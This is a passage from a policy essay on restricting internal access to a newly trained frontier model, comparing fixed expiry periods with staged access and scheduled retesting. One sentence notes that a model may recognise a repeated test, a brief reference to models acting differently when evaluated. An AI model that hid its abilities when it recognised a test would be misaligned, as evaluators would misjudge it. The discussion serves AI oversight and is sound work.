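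Under Amodei's proposed law, the wait would end after 60 to 90 days unless a qualified agency extended it. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of an AI video company whom Freedom Bunker quotes, objects that this puts too much trust in the regulator. If the agency were slow, a dangerous model could also pass the deadline before anyone had finished examining it. A lighter restriction could instead replace the one that expires. For example, a ban on using the model for capabilities research could become permission to use it under monitoring, with full access only after the tests are complete.

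Lifting restrictions gradually would also keep a capabilities team from running a backlog of planned experiments all at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that limiting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if progress can largely catch up to where it would have been, and either the limit ends suddenly or developers evade it. felipecalerof prefers limits that can be tightened or loosened as evidence comes in, partly because no one can time a pause precisely, and pausing too early also prevents people from learning when they need a pause.

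Scheduled retesting shortens mistakes that an expiry date would leave in place for months. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such policies commonly set out when and how often developers must test their models, including before and after deployment. The same schedule could apply to restrictions. If each test has an even chance of revealing that a model was overrated, the restriction lasts for two tests on average. That is two months with monthly tests and six with quarterly ones. In general:

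average length of a mistaken restriction = time between tests / chance that a test reveals the mistake

Improving the test therefore helps as much as testing more often. Repeating the same test may not help at all, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

Giving teams access in stages can supply better evidence of how much the model speeds up research. The company might start with the people who test the model for dangerous behaviour, then add interpretability and alignment teams, and finally a few capabilities researchers. At each stage, it could compare how quickly similar projects go with the new model and with the previous one. If alignment teams finish coding and experiments no faster than before, the model is unlikely to be transforming AI research, and the company has a reason to lift the restriction early. If they finish three times as fast, it has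 a reason to keep capabilities teams waiting.

A model's effect on safety research is imperfect evidence of its wider research ability, because it could speed up alignment experiments without speeding up capabilities research. But a company that gives its safety researchers the model on the first day starts collecting this evidence right away. A company that locks everyone out has to wait for outside tests or a special trial to find out whether it overestimated the model.
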